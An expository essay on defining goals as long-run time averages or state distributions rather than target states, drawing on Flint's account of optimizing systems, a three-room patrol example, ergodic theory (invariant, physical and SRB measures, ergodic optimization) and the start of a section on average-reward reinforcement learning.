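# Goals defined as long-run time averages or state distributions

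## Reaching a state and keeping up a long-run pattern

In most formal accounts, a goal is a condition that an agent (a person, an animal, a robot, a program) works to make true of the world. Of all the states the world could be in, some are wanted, and the agent succeeds if the world ends up in one of those. This definition fits many goals, such as building a house, where the team is done once the house exists.

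Keeping a room near 20 degrees is a bit different, because the task is never finished. The temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room overshoots. A good result is a room that stays close to 20 nearly all the time, which takes more than reaching 20 once. A night watchman's task differs even more from the house builders', because there is no place in the building where he should end up or stay. He has to keep up a pattern of rounds that gives every corridor its share of the night. Goals like his concern long-run statistics: an average over time, a rate, or the proportion of time a system spends in each of its possible states.

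### Target sets and basins

The terms for describing goals like building a house come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A state (or configuration) is a complete description of a system at one moment. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes by a rule that depends on the state itself, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through from a given start. Many such systems settle into an attractor, a set of states towards which the system tends from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin of attraction. For example, a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor and the valley is its basin.

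In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) builds an account of goal-directed systems from these parts. He argues that a computer program solving an optimization problem and a group of people building a house are both optimizing systems, meaning systems that tend to evolve from any state in a broad basin towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs them on the way.

For the house, Flint imagines the builders inside a closed chamber with food, lighting, power, materials and a blueprint. The basin is every arrangement of the chamber's contents that still includes viable builders and usable materials. The target set is every arrangement in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day, and the system moves toward the target again. If the intruder scrambles the chamber's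 atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain, the system has left its basin. Flint treats the tendency to reach the target as a property of the whole chamber and does not separate the thing that optimizes from the thing it works on.

Flint also requires that the target set be small relative to the basin. A rock on a beach stays a rock, but there is no wide range of other arrangements that would turn into it, so Flint does not count it as an optimizing system. He rules out a bottle cap that keeps water in its bottle for the same reason. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe drifts towards states of maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible states are already about that disordered. The target set therefore fills almost the whole basin, and Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or at best an extremely weak one.

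*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to define Flint's terms precisely in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. A "property" is a set of states. A trajectory achieves the property if it enters the set at some step, and fixes it if it stays in the set from some step onward. The basin of a pattern of cells is the largest collection of surroundings from which the pattern achieves the property. If the property is broad enough, every trajectory achieves it immediately from any surroundings, so these definitions are interesting only when the property's size is restricted. The post suggests several ways to measure size, such as counting the states or taking the length of the set's shortest description, but doesn't choose one.

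Flint added the smallness condition himself; it is not part of the notion of an attractor. John Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) reviews the definitions then in use, finds no agreement on the best one, and proposes another. Under Milnor's definition, a closed set of states is an attractor if the starting points whose trajectories end up accumulating in it have positive volume, and if no smaller closed set would do for practically all of the same starting points. The set does not have to be small. One of Milnor's examples is a circle that turns, at every step, by a fixed irrational fraction of a full turn. A point on it never returns exactly to an earlier position, but in time it passes as close as one likes to every position on the circle, so the attractor is the entire circle.

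Milnor thought his constructions "probably not too interesting" for maps that preserve volume, such as this rotation, because every attractor of such a map coincides (up to a set of zero volume) with the set of points it attracts. That seems right if we describe long-run behaviour only by the set of places the point tends to, since for the rotating point that set includes every place. The rest of its long-run behaviour is how it divides its time among them.

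### True at the end, true throughout, true often enough

Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* (2023) defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in the final state, and a maintenance goal as one that must be true in every state the agent passes through. It also lists transient goals, which must become true at some point along the way, and resource goals, such as using little fuel. In its running example, a robot carries coffee and mail between locations. Sam no longer wanting coffee at the end is an achievement goal, while the robot staying out of the laboratory the whole time would be a maintenance goal.

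An exercise in AIMA-exercises, an open collection of problems for another standard textbook, illustrates the reason for the distinction by pointing out that nobody achieves the goal of suspending a chandelier above the ground by throwing it in the air. The exercise's definition is slightly looser than Poole and Mackworth's, because it requires the condition to hold continuously only from some given state onward. If the heated room starts at 12 degrees, it has already failed to be "near 20 in every state", but it can still be "near 20 from some point on" once it warms up.

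Even the looser version is stricter than most people want for their living rooms. If someone props the front door open for ten minutes in January and the temperature falls to 16 degrees, the goal has failed for good. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) met a similar problem in *Maintainability*. They observed that most agents have goals that restrict the whole trajectory and not just its end. They argued that the established notion of stability is too strong to express the maintenance goals of many software agents, and offered a weaker one. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier characterizations of maintenance in worlds that change around the agent.

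One fix is to allow lapses as long as they end. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. An achievement goal for a condition φ becomes "eventually φ", and a maintenance goal becomes "always φ". They also describe a reactive maintenance goal, under which the agent waits until φ fails and then restores it, written as "always, if φ fails, then eventually φ again". This allows for the open door, but it is far too permissive because it sets no limit on how long or how often φ may fail, so a room that reaches 20 degrees for one minute every year satisfies it.

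What is missing is a quantity. The simplest is a time average. Pick something measurable about the state, call it $f$, record its value at every step, and take the mean over the first $T$ steps:

$$\bar f_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f(s_t).$$

The time average is the limit of $\bar f_T$ as $T$ goes to infinity, which may not exist. If $f$ equals 1 when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise, the time average is the share of time the room spends in that band. The shares of time spent in each possible state add up to one and form a distribution over states. A statistical goal is a condition on such numbers, for example that the room is in the band at least 95% of the time.

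So statistical goals are a third kind of goal, beside achievement and maintenance. A statistical goal has no final state that would complete it, and it tolerates excursions, in the limit any finite number of them. No finite record can show whether it has been met. A completed house proves that the builders achieved their goal, and a single loss of breathable air proves that a life-support system failed to maintain its own, but a room that was too cold for half of the past year could still be warm enough 95% of the time in the long run. This is a problem for the room's occupants, because meeting the goal doesn't guarantee them a comfortable year.

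Enlarging a target set does not let it show how often the system visits each state. Flint mentions a heat regulator that keeps a house within a desired range, and 19 to 21 degrees looks like a good target set until the room occasionally reads 16. If the set has to contain every state the system revisits, it has to include the rare bad ones along with the rest. A review beneath Flint's essay contains a related objection, that set membership is all or nothing, while theories of agency more naturally use utility functions, which grade states by degree. Grading helps with the room, where 20.5 is better than 16, but it still assigns value to single states, and the watchman's goal is not about the merits of any single corridor.

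*Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) treats a logic that relaxes the usual requirement that φ always hold until some event ψ. Instead, φ must hold "sufficiently often" until ψ, meaning in at least a ratio $r$ of the positions before it. Setting $r = 1$ restores the classical version. The logic is more expressive, but its satisfiability problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every formula whether some sequence satisfies it.

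Another approach has no closing event and constrains the limit directly. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) concerns Markov decision processes, models in which an agent's action in a state fixes the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A goal can be a lower and an upper bound on the long-run proportion of time the agent spends in a group of states. The planner then looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest average reward within those bounds. In *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021), Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a single policy meeting both a temporal-logic requirement and bounds on long-run proportions of time.

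### The three-room patrol

A small example shows the difference between reaching a state and keeping up a long-run pattern. A robot guards three rooms, A, B and C, and is in exactly one of them at each time step. Its task is to spend a third of its time in each room. Without control, it is in A with probability 0.8, in B with probability 0.1 and in C with probability 0.1, independently at each step. Over 300 steps, the uncontrolled robot spends on average 240 steps in A and 30 in each of the others, while its task requires about 100 in each room.

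None of the ordinary kinds of goal captures this task. The uncontrolled robot already meets the achievement goal of having looked into every room by the end of a 30-step shift on about 92% of shifts, since it misses B with probability $0.9^{30}$, about 4%, and likewise C. The maintenance goal "be in A, B or C" holds whatever the robot does, and any stricter one, such as "be in A or B", excludes a room the robot must visit. The reactive goal "whenever the robot is out of a room, it eventually comes back" is true of the uncontrolled robot with probability one for all three rooms, yet that robot goes ten steps between visits to B on average, and the task requires a visit every three. Grading the rooms by utility does not work either. If B gets the highest grade, the robot should stay in B, and if all three get the same grade, staying in any room is as good as patrolling.

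Shares of time do capture it. In the frequency logic, one would require the robot to be in each room for at least a third of the steps until the shift ends. Since the shares add up to one, each must then be exactly a third. In the steady-state version, one sets both the lower and upper bounds for each room to one third, or loosens them to, say, 0.30 and 0.37.

Under Flint's definition, the set of states the robot tends towards is {A, B, C}, because it has to visit every room again and again. That is the whole state space, and the basin is the same set. The target is therefore as large as the basin on any measure of size, so the smallness condition fails. The wiki page *Defining optimization* similarly remarks that, in some sense, optimization is not possible in systems whose trajectories all eventually spread out over the state space, as those of a well-run patrol do by design.

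Yet the robot clearly keeps up a pattern. Suppose someone locks it in A for its first 1,000 steps, after which it patrols evenly. Its share of time in A is 40% by step 10,000, 34% by step 100,000, and 33.4% by step 1,000,000. The effect of the disturbance fades, much as the builders' missing walls do, although no set of rooms distinguishes the state before the recovery from the state after it.

A defender of target sets can reply by putting more into the state. If the state includes both the robot's current room and a running tally of its visits, then "the tally is close to even" is a fairly small set of states that the robot enters and stays in. This works formally, but the robot doesn't need a tally to keep up the pattern. It can pick a room at random at each step, with equal probabilities, and have no memory of where it has been. The tally is a fact about the trajectory that an observer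 has added to the state to make the old definition apply. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues could accept the goal in its original form, since on their view any property of whole runs can in principle be a goal.

Another approach keeps the rooms as they are but treats the probability distribution over them as the state. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a whole distribution over states as its target, because a robot's mean velocity does not determine how often it exceeds a speed limit. The paper then applies the earlier terms for states to distributions. A target distribution is stable if a system whose distribution starts near it stays near it, and attractive if the gap between the current distribution and the target shrinks to zero. The patrol then has a tiny target again, the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)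 among all the ways of dividing probability between three rooms.

The move brings two complications. The first is that "the distribution" can mean two things. Shen and colleagues mean the probabilities of the states at one moment, across many repeated runs, whereas a share of time belongs to a single run. Suppose the robot always starts in A and visits the rooms in strict order, A, B, C, A, B, C. It spends a third of its time in each room, but at step 3,000 it is certain to be in A, and its distribution at any one moment never gets closer to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The robot that picks rooms at random meets both standards. In general, neither standard is sensitive to the order of visits. A robot that spends 1,000 steps in A, then 1,000 in B, then 1,000 in C, and repeats this forever, also has perfect shares, but it leaves each room unguarded for 2,000 steps at a time.

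The second, deeper complication is that the uncontrolled robot has a long-run distribution too, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). It settles there from any starting room and returns there after any disturbance that does not break it. Like the patrol's distribution, this one is a single point. If keeping up a definite long-run distribution were enough for having a goal, the robot would have one before anybody gave it a task, and so would many things that merely move at random. Is the target of a system like the patrol better described as a region that the system enters, or as a regime, a set of long-run statistics that it settles into and keeps? If it is a regime, what else must be true of a system before it makes sense to call that regime its goal?

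## When long-run averages exist: invariant and SRB measures

A goal can be defined by a system's long-run statistics only if those statistics exist. They exist for the patrolling robot because it picks its room at random, so the share of time it spends in each room settles down with probability one. Among systems that follow a fixed rule, some never settle, and some settle to different statistics from different starting states. Even when a theorem guarantees that averages exist, it may cover only starting states that nobody will ever encounter. Ergodic theory is the branch of mathematics that studies these cases.

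### Distributions that the dynamics leave unchanged

Let $F$ be the rule that takes each state to the next one, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. An invariant measure is a probability distribution $\mu$ over states that $F$ leaves unchanged. If you draw a state from $\mu$ and run the system for one step, the new state also has distribution $\mu$. In symbols, $\mu(F^{-1}(E)) = \mu(E)$ for every set $E$, where $F^{-1}(E)$ contains the states that $F$ sends into $E$.

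For a Markov chain, an invariant measure is the same thing as a stationary distribution, such as the uncontrolled robot's (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). For Milnor's irrationally rotating circle, the uniform distribution is the only invariant distribution. In the long run, every point on that circle spends a share of its time in each arc equal to the arc's share of the circumference.

The Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem of 1937 states that $F$ has at least one invariant measure if $F$ is continuous and the states form a compact space (for a region of ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded). The proof builds the measure from any trajectory by giving each of its first $n$ states the weight $1/n$. Applying $F$ to these states drops the first and adds a new one at the end, so the distribution changes only by a weight of $1/n$ at each end. Compactness guarantees that these distributions converge along some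 sequence of ever larger $n$, and continuity guarantees that $F$ leaves the limit unchanged.

Both assumptions are needed. The rule "add 1" on the entire number line is continuous, but it keeps moving every distribution to the right, so none is invariant. For an example without continuity, let $F$ halve every number between 0 and 1 except 0 itself, which it sends to 1. An invariant measure would have to give 0 no weight, because no state leads there. It would then give no weight to the numbers above 1/2, since only 0 leads there, and therefore none to the numbers above 1/4, and so on. This leaves no weight anywhere, so no invariant probability measure exists.

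### Birkhoff's theorem and ergodic parts

The Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem does not establish how many invariant measures there are or whether a given trajectory's time averages match one of them. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, from 1931, addresses the second question. If $\mu$ is an invariant measure and the quantity $f$ has a finite average under $\mu$, then the time average of $f$ exists for $\mu$-almost every starting state, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero under $\mu$. The theorem requires neither continuity nor compactness.

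The time average can still differ from one start to another. For example, the robot's building might have two wings with a locked door between them, and a coin flip might decide where the robot starts. The distribution that gives half its weight to each wing is invariant, and the long-run share of time in the east wing exists for every run. But that share is 1 on half the runs and 0 on the others, so the value 1/2 is an average over runs and is not the time average of any single run. The same mismatch causes trouble for averages of reward.

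Such a measure falls apart into two invariant pieces. A measure that cannot be split in this way is ergodic. The equivalent definition that Carrasco, Obata and colleagues (2026) use in *Expanding on Average Diffeomorphisms* is that every invariant set of states has probability 0 or 1. For an ergodic $\mu$, Birkhoff's theorem takes its strongest form:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f(F^t(s)) = \int f\,d\mu \quad\text{for } \mu\text{-almost every } s.$$

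The time average of $f$ along one trajectory equals the average of $f$ over all states, weighted by $\mu$. Every invariant measure is a mixture of ergodic ones, just as the two-wing distribution is a mixture of an east-wing and a west-wing distribution. So each ergodic measure describes a single regime, and a mixture describes uncertainty about which regime a trajectory is in.

### The logistic map

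Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that time averages converge only for $\mu$-almost every starting state. This can be a severe limitation, because $\mu$ itself determines which starting states may be ignored.

The logistic map is $F(x) = 4x(1-x)$ on the numbers from 0 to 1, a stripped-down model of a population that grows while it is small and collapses when it is crowded. Its behaviour looks erratic, but a change of variable makes it simple. Write $x = \sin^2(\pi\theta)$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Then $4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta) = \sin^2(2\pi\theta)$, so one step of the map does nothing more than double $\theta$, discarding any whole number. Doubling preserves the uniform distribution, because the values of $\theta$ that land in an interval come from two intervals of half its length. A uniform $\theta$ therefore gives an invariant measure for $x$. The probability that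 $x$ is at most $a$ is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{a}$, and differentiating gives the density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

By symmetry the average of $x$ is 1/2. The density is highest near 0 and 1, so the share of time below 0.1 is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.1}$, about 20.5%, while the equally wide band from 0.45 to 0.55 gets about 6.4%. This measure is ergodic, and because its density is positive everywhere, any set to which it gives probability zero also has zero length. The starting points that Birkhoff's theorem excludes therefore have zero total length, and a trajectory that starts from a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 will show these shares with probability one.

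The map fixes the number 3/4, since $4 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac14 = \frac34$, so the distribution with all its weight on 3/4 is invariant and ergodic. By Birkhoff's theorem, the time average of $x$ is 3/4 for almost every start. But "almost every" is relative to this distribution, so the theorem guarantees the result only for the start 3/4 itself. The slope of the map there is $-2$, so a small distance from 3/4 roughly doubles at each step, and a trajectory that begins one millionth away is more than a tenth away after about 17 steps. Some other starts, such as 1/4, land exactly on 3/4, but together they have zero length.

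The map has infinitely many invariant measures of this kind. It sends 0.345 and 0.905 (rounded) to each other, and the measure that gives each a weight of one half has an average of 0.625. Each longer cycle also has its own invariant measure. All of these count as regimes if invariance is the only requirement, but none describes the long-run behavior from a typical starting point.

### Physical measures and SRB measures

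An observer would want a measure that describes the long-run behavior of a noticeable amount of starting states, with "noticeable" judged independently of the measure. Luzzatto, Veconi and War (2025), in *Finite Time Hyperbolic Coordinates*, define the basin of a measure $\mu$ as the set of starts whose shares of time converge to $\mu$, and they call $\mu$ physical if its basin has positive volume (length, on an interval). These basins group starts by their long-run statistics, whereas Flint's group them by where they end up. For the logistic map, the measure with density $\rho$ is physical, and its basin is the whole interval apart from a set of length zero. The measure concentrated at 3/4 is not physical.

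Volume is a natural reference measure because someone who starts an experiment or a simulation at random is in effect choosing the starting point according to volume. Ben Ovadia and Burguet (2025) give this reason in *Generalized u-Gibbs measures for C^∞ diffeomorphisms* and add that, by Liouville's theorem, volume is itself invariant in a closed mechanical system without friction. Birkhoff's theorem then applies directly to volume-typical starting points. It no longer does when there is friction, or a steady supply of heat like the sun's to the atmosphere, because volume shrinks in such systems and their invariant measures may all be concentrated on sets of zero volume.

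SRB measures, named after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, are the usual way to close this gap. Their definition is geometric and does not mention starting states. At a typical state of a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast in some directions and converge in others. The Lyapunov exponents are the long-run rates of separation (positive) and convergence (negative). The expanding directions fit together into curves or surfaces called unstable leaves. An invariant measure can be sliced along these leaves, and it is an SRB measure if the slice on each leaf has a density with respect to the leaf's own length or area. Such a measure is smooth along the expanding directions but may be fractal across the contracting ones.

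A short argument leads from here to a physical measure. Two states separated only along a contracting direction have converging trajectories, so they share all their long-run averages. If typical states fill a positive amount of a leaf, then the states reached from them along the contracting directions form a set of positive volume, all with the same statistics. The argument requires every direction to be expanding or contracting, as does the theorem that an ergodic SRB measure with no zero exponents is physical.

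Without that condition, a system can have an SRB measure but no physical measure, or the reverse. Ben Ovadia and Burguet describe a system with four coordinates, two of which evolve chaotically while the other two never change. It has SRB measures because the long-run distribution of the chaotic part is smooth along its expanding direction. It has no physical measure because each value of the fixed coordinates has its own long-run distribution, and the set of starting states with exactly that value has zero volume. Conversely, a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley has a physical measure, concentrated on one state, but no expanding direction along which that measure could be smooth.

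A second test for SRB measures uses entropy, the rate at which a trajectory produces new information. Entropy never exceeds the sum of the positive exponents, and for maps that are smooth enough, the two are equal if and only if the measure is SRB. In the logistic map, the measure with density $\rho$ and the measure at 3/4 both have an exponent of 1 bit per step, because errors double on average. The first also has an entropy of 1 bit per step, but the second has an entropy of zero, since a trajectory that stays put produces no information. Researchers are still working out how smooth the map must be. *SRB measures for C^{1+Dini} diffeomorphisms* (Ding, Gan and Tong, 2026) extends the equivalence to a class of maps with barely more than one continuous derivative, provided that the expansion dominates in a suitable sense. It also constructs maps with exactly one continuous derivative for which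 the equivalence fails.

### Systems with no regime, and systems with several

The simplest system without a physical measure is one whose state never changes. Since $F(s) = s$ for every state, every state is its own regime, and each basin is a single point. Luzzatto and colleagues use this as their first example. The lack of a physical measure does little harm here, because nobody would look for a goal in such a system.

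A more serious failure occurs in an example that goes back to Bowen. A flow in the plane has two saddle points, A and B, which trajectories approach along one direction and leave along another. One path leads from A to B and another leads from B back to A, and together they enclose an eye-shaped region. A trajectory that starts inside spirals outwards towards this boundary. On each lap it passes closer to A and B, so it spends longer near them. If contraction at both saddles is twice as fast as expansion, each stay is about twice as long as the one before.

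Suppose the stays last 1 step at A, 2 at B, 4 at A, 8 at B and so on. At the end of each stay at A, the trajectory has spent about two thirds of its time there. By the end of the following stay at B, the share at A has fallen to about one third. The share swings between these values forever, so the time average doesn't exist. Dynamicists call this historic behaviour. Starting points with this behaviour fill the eye, apart from its centre, so they have positive volume. In the terms of the Krylov–Bogolyubov proof, different sequences of ever larger $n$ give different limits.

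This makes a goal such as "spend at least half the time at A" hard to apply, because the share of time spent at A never settles above or below one half. A convention can repair the definition. For instance, the trajectory in the eye fails the goal if we use the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, and meets it if we use the highest.

A system can also have several regimes at once. This is harmless if the basins lie side by side, like two valleys with a ridge between them. But an example by the mathematician Ittai Kan shows how tangled they can be. A state is a point on a cylinder, with an angle $\theta$ (as a fraction of a full turn) and a height $h$ between 0 and 1. Each step triples the angle and changes the height to

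$$h + \tfrac{1}{32}\cos(2\pi\theta)\,h(1-h).$$

Near the bottom edge, each step multiplies the height by about $1 + \frac{1}{32}\cos(2\pi\theta)$. As the angle spreads evenly round the cylinder, these factors average 1, but their logarithms average less than zero, so their product shrinks towards zero. Near the top edge, the gap to that edge shrinks for the same reason. Each edge therefore attracts a set of starting points with positive area and carries a physical measure.

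On the line $\theta = 0$, however, the cosine is always 1 and the height only rises, while on the line $\theta = 1/2$ it only falls. Repeated tripling takes some angles exactly to 0 and others exactly to 1/2, and every interval of angles contains both kinds. As a result, every patch of the cylinder's interior contains a positive area of starting points that go to the top and a positive area that go to the bottom. Measuring the starting point to any finite precision therefore can't determine where the system will end up. Flint's optimizing systems return to their target after a disturbance because they are still inside its basin, but here even an arbitrarily small disturbance can move the system into the other basin.

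### Which systems have SRB measures

Jacob Palis conjectured that such trouble is exceptional, and that a typical system has finitely many physical measures whose basins together cover all starting points except a set of zero volume. Nobody has proved this in general, and the existing proofs concern systems with enough expansion and contraction.

The best-understood case is uniform hyperbolicity, in which every relevant state has only expanding and contracting directions, which vary continuously and have rates bounded away from zero. Axiom A systems are uniformly hyperbolic on the part of the state space where trajectories keep returning, and Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen built the first SRB measures on the attractors of these systems in the 1970s. Carrasco and colleagues recall that if the entire space is uniformly hyperbolic and the map is twice differentiable, there are finitely many SRB measures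 and their basins together have full volume, as in Palis's conjecture.

Most chaotic systems are less uniform. Marcelo Viana conjectured that an SRB measure exists if the exponents are non-zero at almost every start. This is settled for smooth (infinitely differentiable) invertible maps of a surface. Buzzi (2026), in *Discontinuity of Lyapunov exponents vs Entropy for smooth surface diffeomorphisms*, reports that he, Sylvain Crovisier and Omri Sarig proved a strong version: if the exponent is positive on a set of starts with positive area, there is an SRB measure with positive entropy. David Burguet proved it independently and also got control over the basins. For maps with only $r$ derivatives, Burguet's theorem requires the exponent to exceed a threshold that falls as $r$ grows, and that threshold is the best possible.

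In more dimensions, positive exponents alone do not guarantee an SRB measure. Ben Ovadia and Burguet's counterexample combines two systems that don't affect each other. The first is a version of Bowen's eye with a single saddle $p$, whose only other regimes are three fixed points that repel everything near them. The second is a chaotic map of a two-dimensional torus. Every state of the combined system has a positive exponent because the torus map expands everywhere. But the combined system has no SRB measure, because the saddle also has an expanding direction, and any invariant measure has all its weight at the fixed points of the eye, so it cannot be smooth along that direction.

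Almost every start of the combined system still has the same long-run statistics, concentrated at $p$ in the eye and uniform on the torus. In the eye, the share of time spent near $p$ tends to 1 for every trajectory except those at the repelling points, and in the torus almost every trajectory spreads out evenly. The measure that describes these statistics is physical but not SRB. A goal that refers to time averages needs only the physical measure. SRB measures matter because they are the usual way to prove that a physical measure exists.

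Ben Ovadia and Burguet also prove a positive result for smooth invertible maps in any dimension: almost every start with non-zero exponents lies in the basin of an SRB measure. Researchers are still proving existence theorems for systems that also have directions of intermediate behaviour. Carrasco and colleagues, for instance, allow a two-dimensional set of such directions that expand in some places and contract in others. They obtain finitely many SRB measures whose basins together have full volume, provided that expansion outweighs contraction on average in a sense they make precise.

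Checking the conditions for a particular system can be hard. The Hénon map, $(x, y) \mapsto (1 + y - ax^2,\, bx)$, for example, has a formula as short as the logistic map's. In 1991 Michael Benedicks and Lennart Carleson showed that for small $b$, a set of values of $a$ with positive length gives the required expansion, and later work used this to prove that a physical measure exists. Luzzatto and colleagues describe the original argument as so intricate that only a handful of researchers have worked through it. Their paper is the first in a series meant to break it into usable parts.

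### The regime with the highest average

If the quantity $f$ is something desirable, we can ask which regime would be best, as well as which one a system shows. This is the subject of ergodic optimization. Jenkinson (2017), in *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems*, defines the maximum ergodic average as the largest value of $\int f\,d\mu$ over all invariant measures $\mu$. For a continuous map and a continuous $f$ on a compact space, some ergodic measure always attains this maximum. The maximum is also the highest time average that any single trajectory achieves. If a trajectory's running average never converges, its limit superior still cannot exceed the maximum.

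For the logistic map with $f(x) = x$, three lines of algebra give the answer. Let $E$ denote the average under some invariant measure. Invariance means that $x$ and $4x(1-x)$ have the same average, so $E[x] = 4E[x] - 4E[x^2]$, and hence

$$4E[x^2] = 3E[x].$$

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so $4E[x]^2 \le 3E[x]$, which gives $E[x] \le 3/4$. Equality requires $E[x^2] = E[x]^2$, which holds only if $x$ doesn't vary. The optimum is therefore the fixed point 3/4, but typical trajectories don't settle there and instead average 1/2.

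When the optimum is a single state, regimes offer nothing more than states do, and similarly simple optima occur in other systems. Jenkinson discusses the doubling map $\theta \mapsto 2\theta$ (again discarding whole numbers) with the family of quantities $\cos 2\pi(\theta - c)$, one for each number $c$. For every $c$ there is exactly one best measure, and for almost every $c$ it sits on a periodic orbit, which is a finite cycle of states. The exceptions correspond to irrational rates of rotation. For each such rate there is a single value of $c$ whose best measure does not sit on a periodic orbit.

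In numerical experiments in the 1990s, Brian Hunt and Edward Ott saw the same thing in other chaotic systems, and they conjectured that a randomly chosen smooth quantity has a periodic optimum with probability one. In 1999, Guocheng Yuan and Hunt conjectured a version in which "typical" has a topological meaning. They proved part of it, showing that any measure that is optimal for every function in some open set of Lipschitz functions (functions that change at a bounded rate) sits on a periodic orbit. Contreras (2013), in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*, proved the full statement for expanding maps, such as the doubling map. For an open and dense set of Lipschitz functions, there is a single best measure and it sits on a periodic orbit. An arbitrarily small change to $f$ can therefore always make the optimum periodic, and it stays periodic under further changes that are small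 enough. *Ground states and periodic orbits for expanding Thurston maps* (2023) has a version for Axiom A attractors, for a somewhat narrower class of functions.

The probabilistic conjecture took longer to prove. Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, prove it for Lipschitz functions on systems whose states are sequences of symbols in which certain words are forbidden. One step in their proof shows why short cycles tend to have the highest averages. When a long cycle comes back very close to a state it has already visited, one can cut it there and close the two pieces into shorter cycles. The average over the long cycle is nearly a weighted mean of the averages over the short ones, so at least one of them has an average about as high.

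All of this depends on $f$ being reasonably smooth. Thierry Bousch proved that for generic functions that are merely continuous, and may be extremely jagged, the best regime isn't periodic and spreads over the entire state space. Quantities like temperature or speed are normally smooth functions of the state, but a score of 1 inside a temperature band and 0 outside it is not even continuous, so none of these theorems applies to it directly.

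### Are the best regimes just sets of states?

A periodic orbit is a finite set of states, so it can be a target set. Someone who thinks goals are regions to enter could argue that "make the average of $f$ as high as possible" is nearly always an indirect way of specifying such a region.

A technique that Jenkinson calls revelation makes the argument stronger. In the logistic map, replace the grade $x$ of each state by

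$$x + \tfrac13\big(F(x) - x\big) = \tfrac34 - \tfrac43\left(x - \tfrac34\right)^2.$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so they contribute at most 1/3 in total over any number of steps and leave every long-run average unchanged. But under the new grades, 3/4 is the best state, and maximizing the average becomes a maintenance goal of staying where the grade is highest. Jenkinson shows that a correction of this kind exists for every expanding map and every Lipschitz $f$. After the correction, the regimes with the highest average are exactly those that never leave the set of top-graded states.

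That seems to me a real concession to target sets when the goal is to maximize an average, but it has limits. The new grades depend on the rule $F$, so if the dynamics change, the set of top-graded states changes too, while the goal of a high average stays the same. One also can't identify the set from the original grades alone. In the logistic map, the best single state is $x = 1$, which leads to 0 and stays there forever, the worst regime. For the doubling map with $f = \sin 2\pi\theta$, the best single state is 1/4, which also leads to a fixed point, where $f = 0$. The best regime is the cycle 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15, with an average of about 0.48. It includes the state 8/15, whose grade is about $-0.21$, because the trajectory has to pass through it to return to the states with high grades.

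Even whether the optimum is one state or several depends on the variables used to describe the system. The logistic map's fixed point 3/4 corresponds to two values of $\theta$, 1/3 and 2/3, which the doubling map swaps at every step.

In an expanding map every periodic orbit is unstable, so a system left to itself drifts off the best orbit and its long-run behavior follows the physical measure. To keep $x$ at 3/4, something has to correct the errors as fast as they double. A logistic system that averaged close to 0.75 for a million steps would be extremely unlikely under the physical measure, so an observer who found one would have good reason to look for a controller.

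The theorems also apply only to goals that are averages of grades. The patrol's goal is a condition on the whole distribution, and no grading of the three rooms expresses it. A goal that rewards variety is also outside their scope. Jenkinson describes maximizing $t\int f\,d\mu + h(\mu)$, where $h$ is entropy and $t$ is the weight on the average. A periodic orbit has zero entropy. In the logistic map, with $f(x) = x$ and entropy in bits, the fixed point scores $\frac34 t$ and the typical regime scores $\frac12 t + 1$, so the typical regime does better whenever $t$ is below 4. As $t$ grows, the best measure moves towards the fixed point. But at any finite $t$ it has positive entropy and spreads over the whole interval, so no finite list of states describes it.

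## Average reward and recurring goals in reinforcement learning

A logistic map's formula determines its typical long-run behavior. The long-run behavior of a thermostat or a patrolling robot also depends on the actions it chooses. The usual way to rank the possible behaviors is by average reward per step, a measure from reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

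In a finite Markov decision process (MDP), one with finitely many states and actions, let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. Fixing a policy $\pi$, which may choose among actions at random, turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step from a given start:

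$$g_\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

For a fixed policy, the limit of the average reward always exists. If an agent can change its policy over time, its running average may oscillate forever, like the trajectory in Bowen's eye. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the long-run average as the lowest level to which the expected average keeps returning. This choice doesn't affect the optimum, because in a finite MDP some fixed policy is optimal and its average converges.

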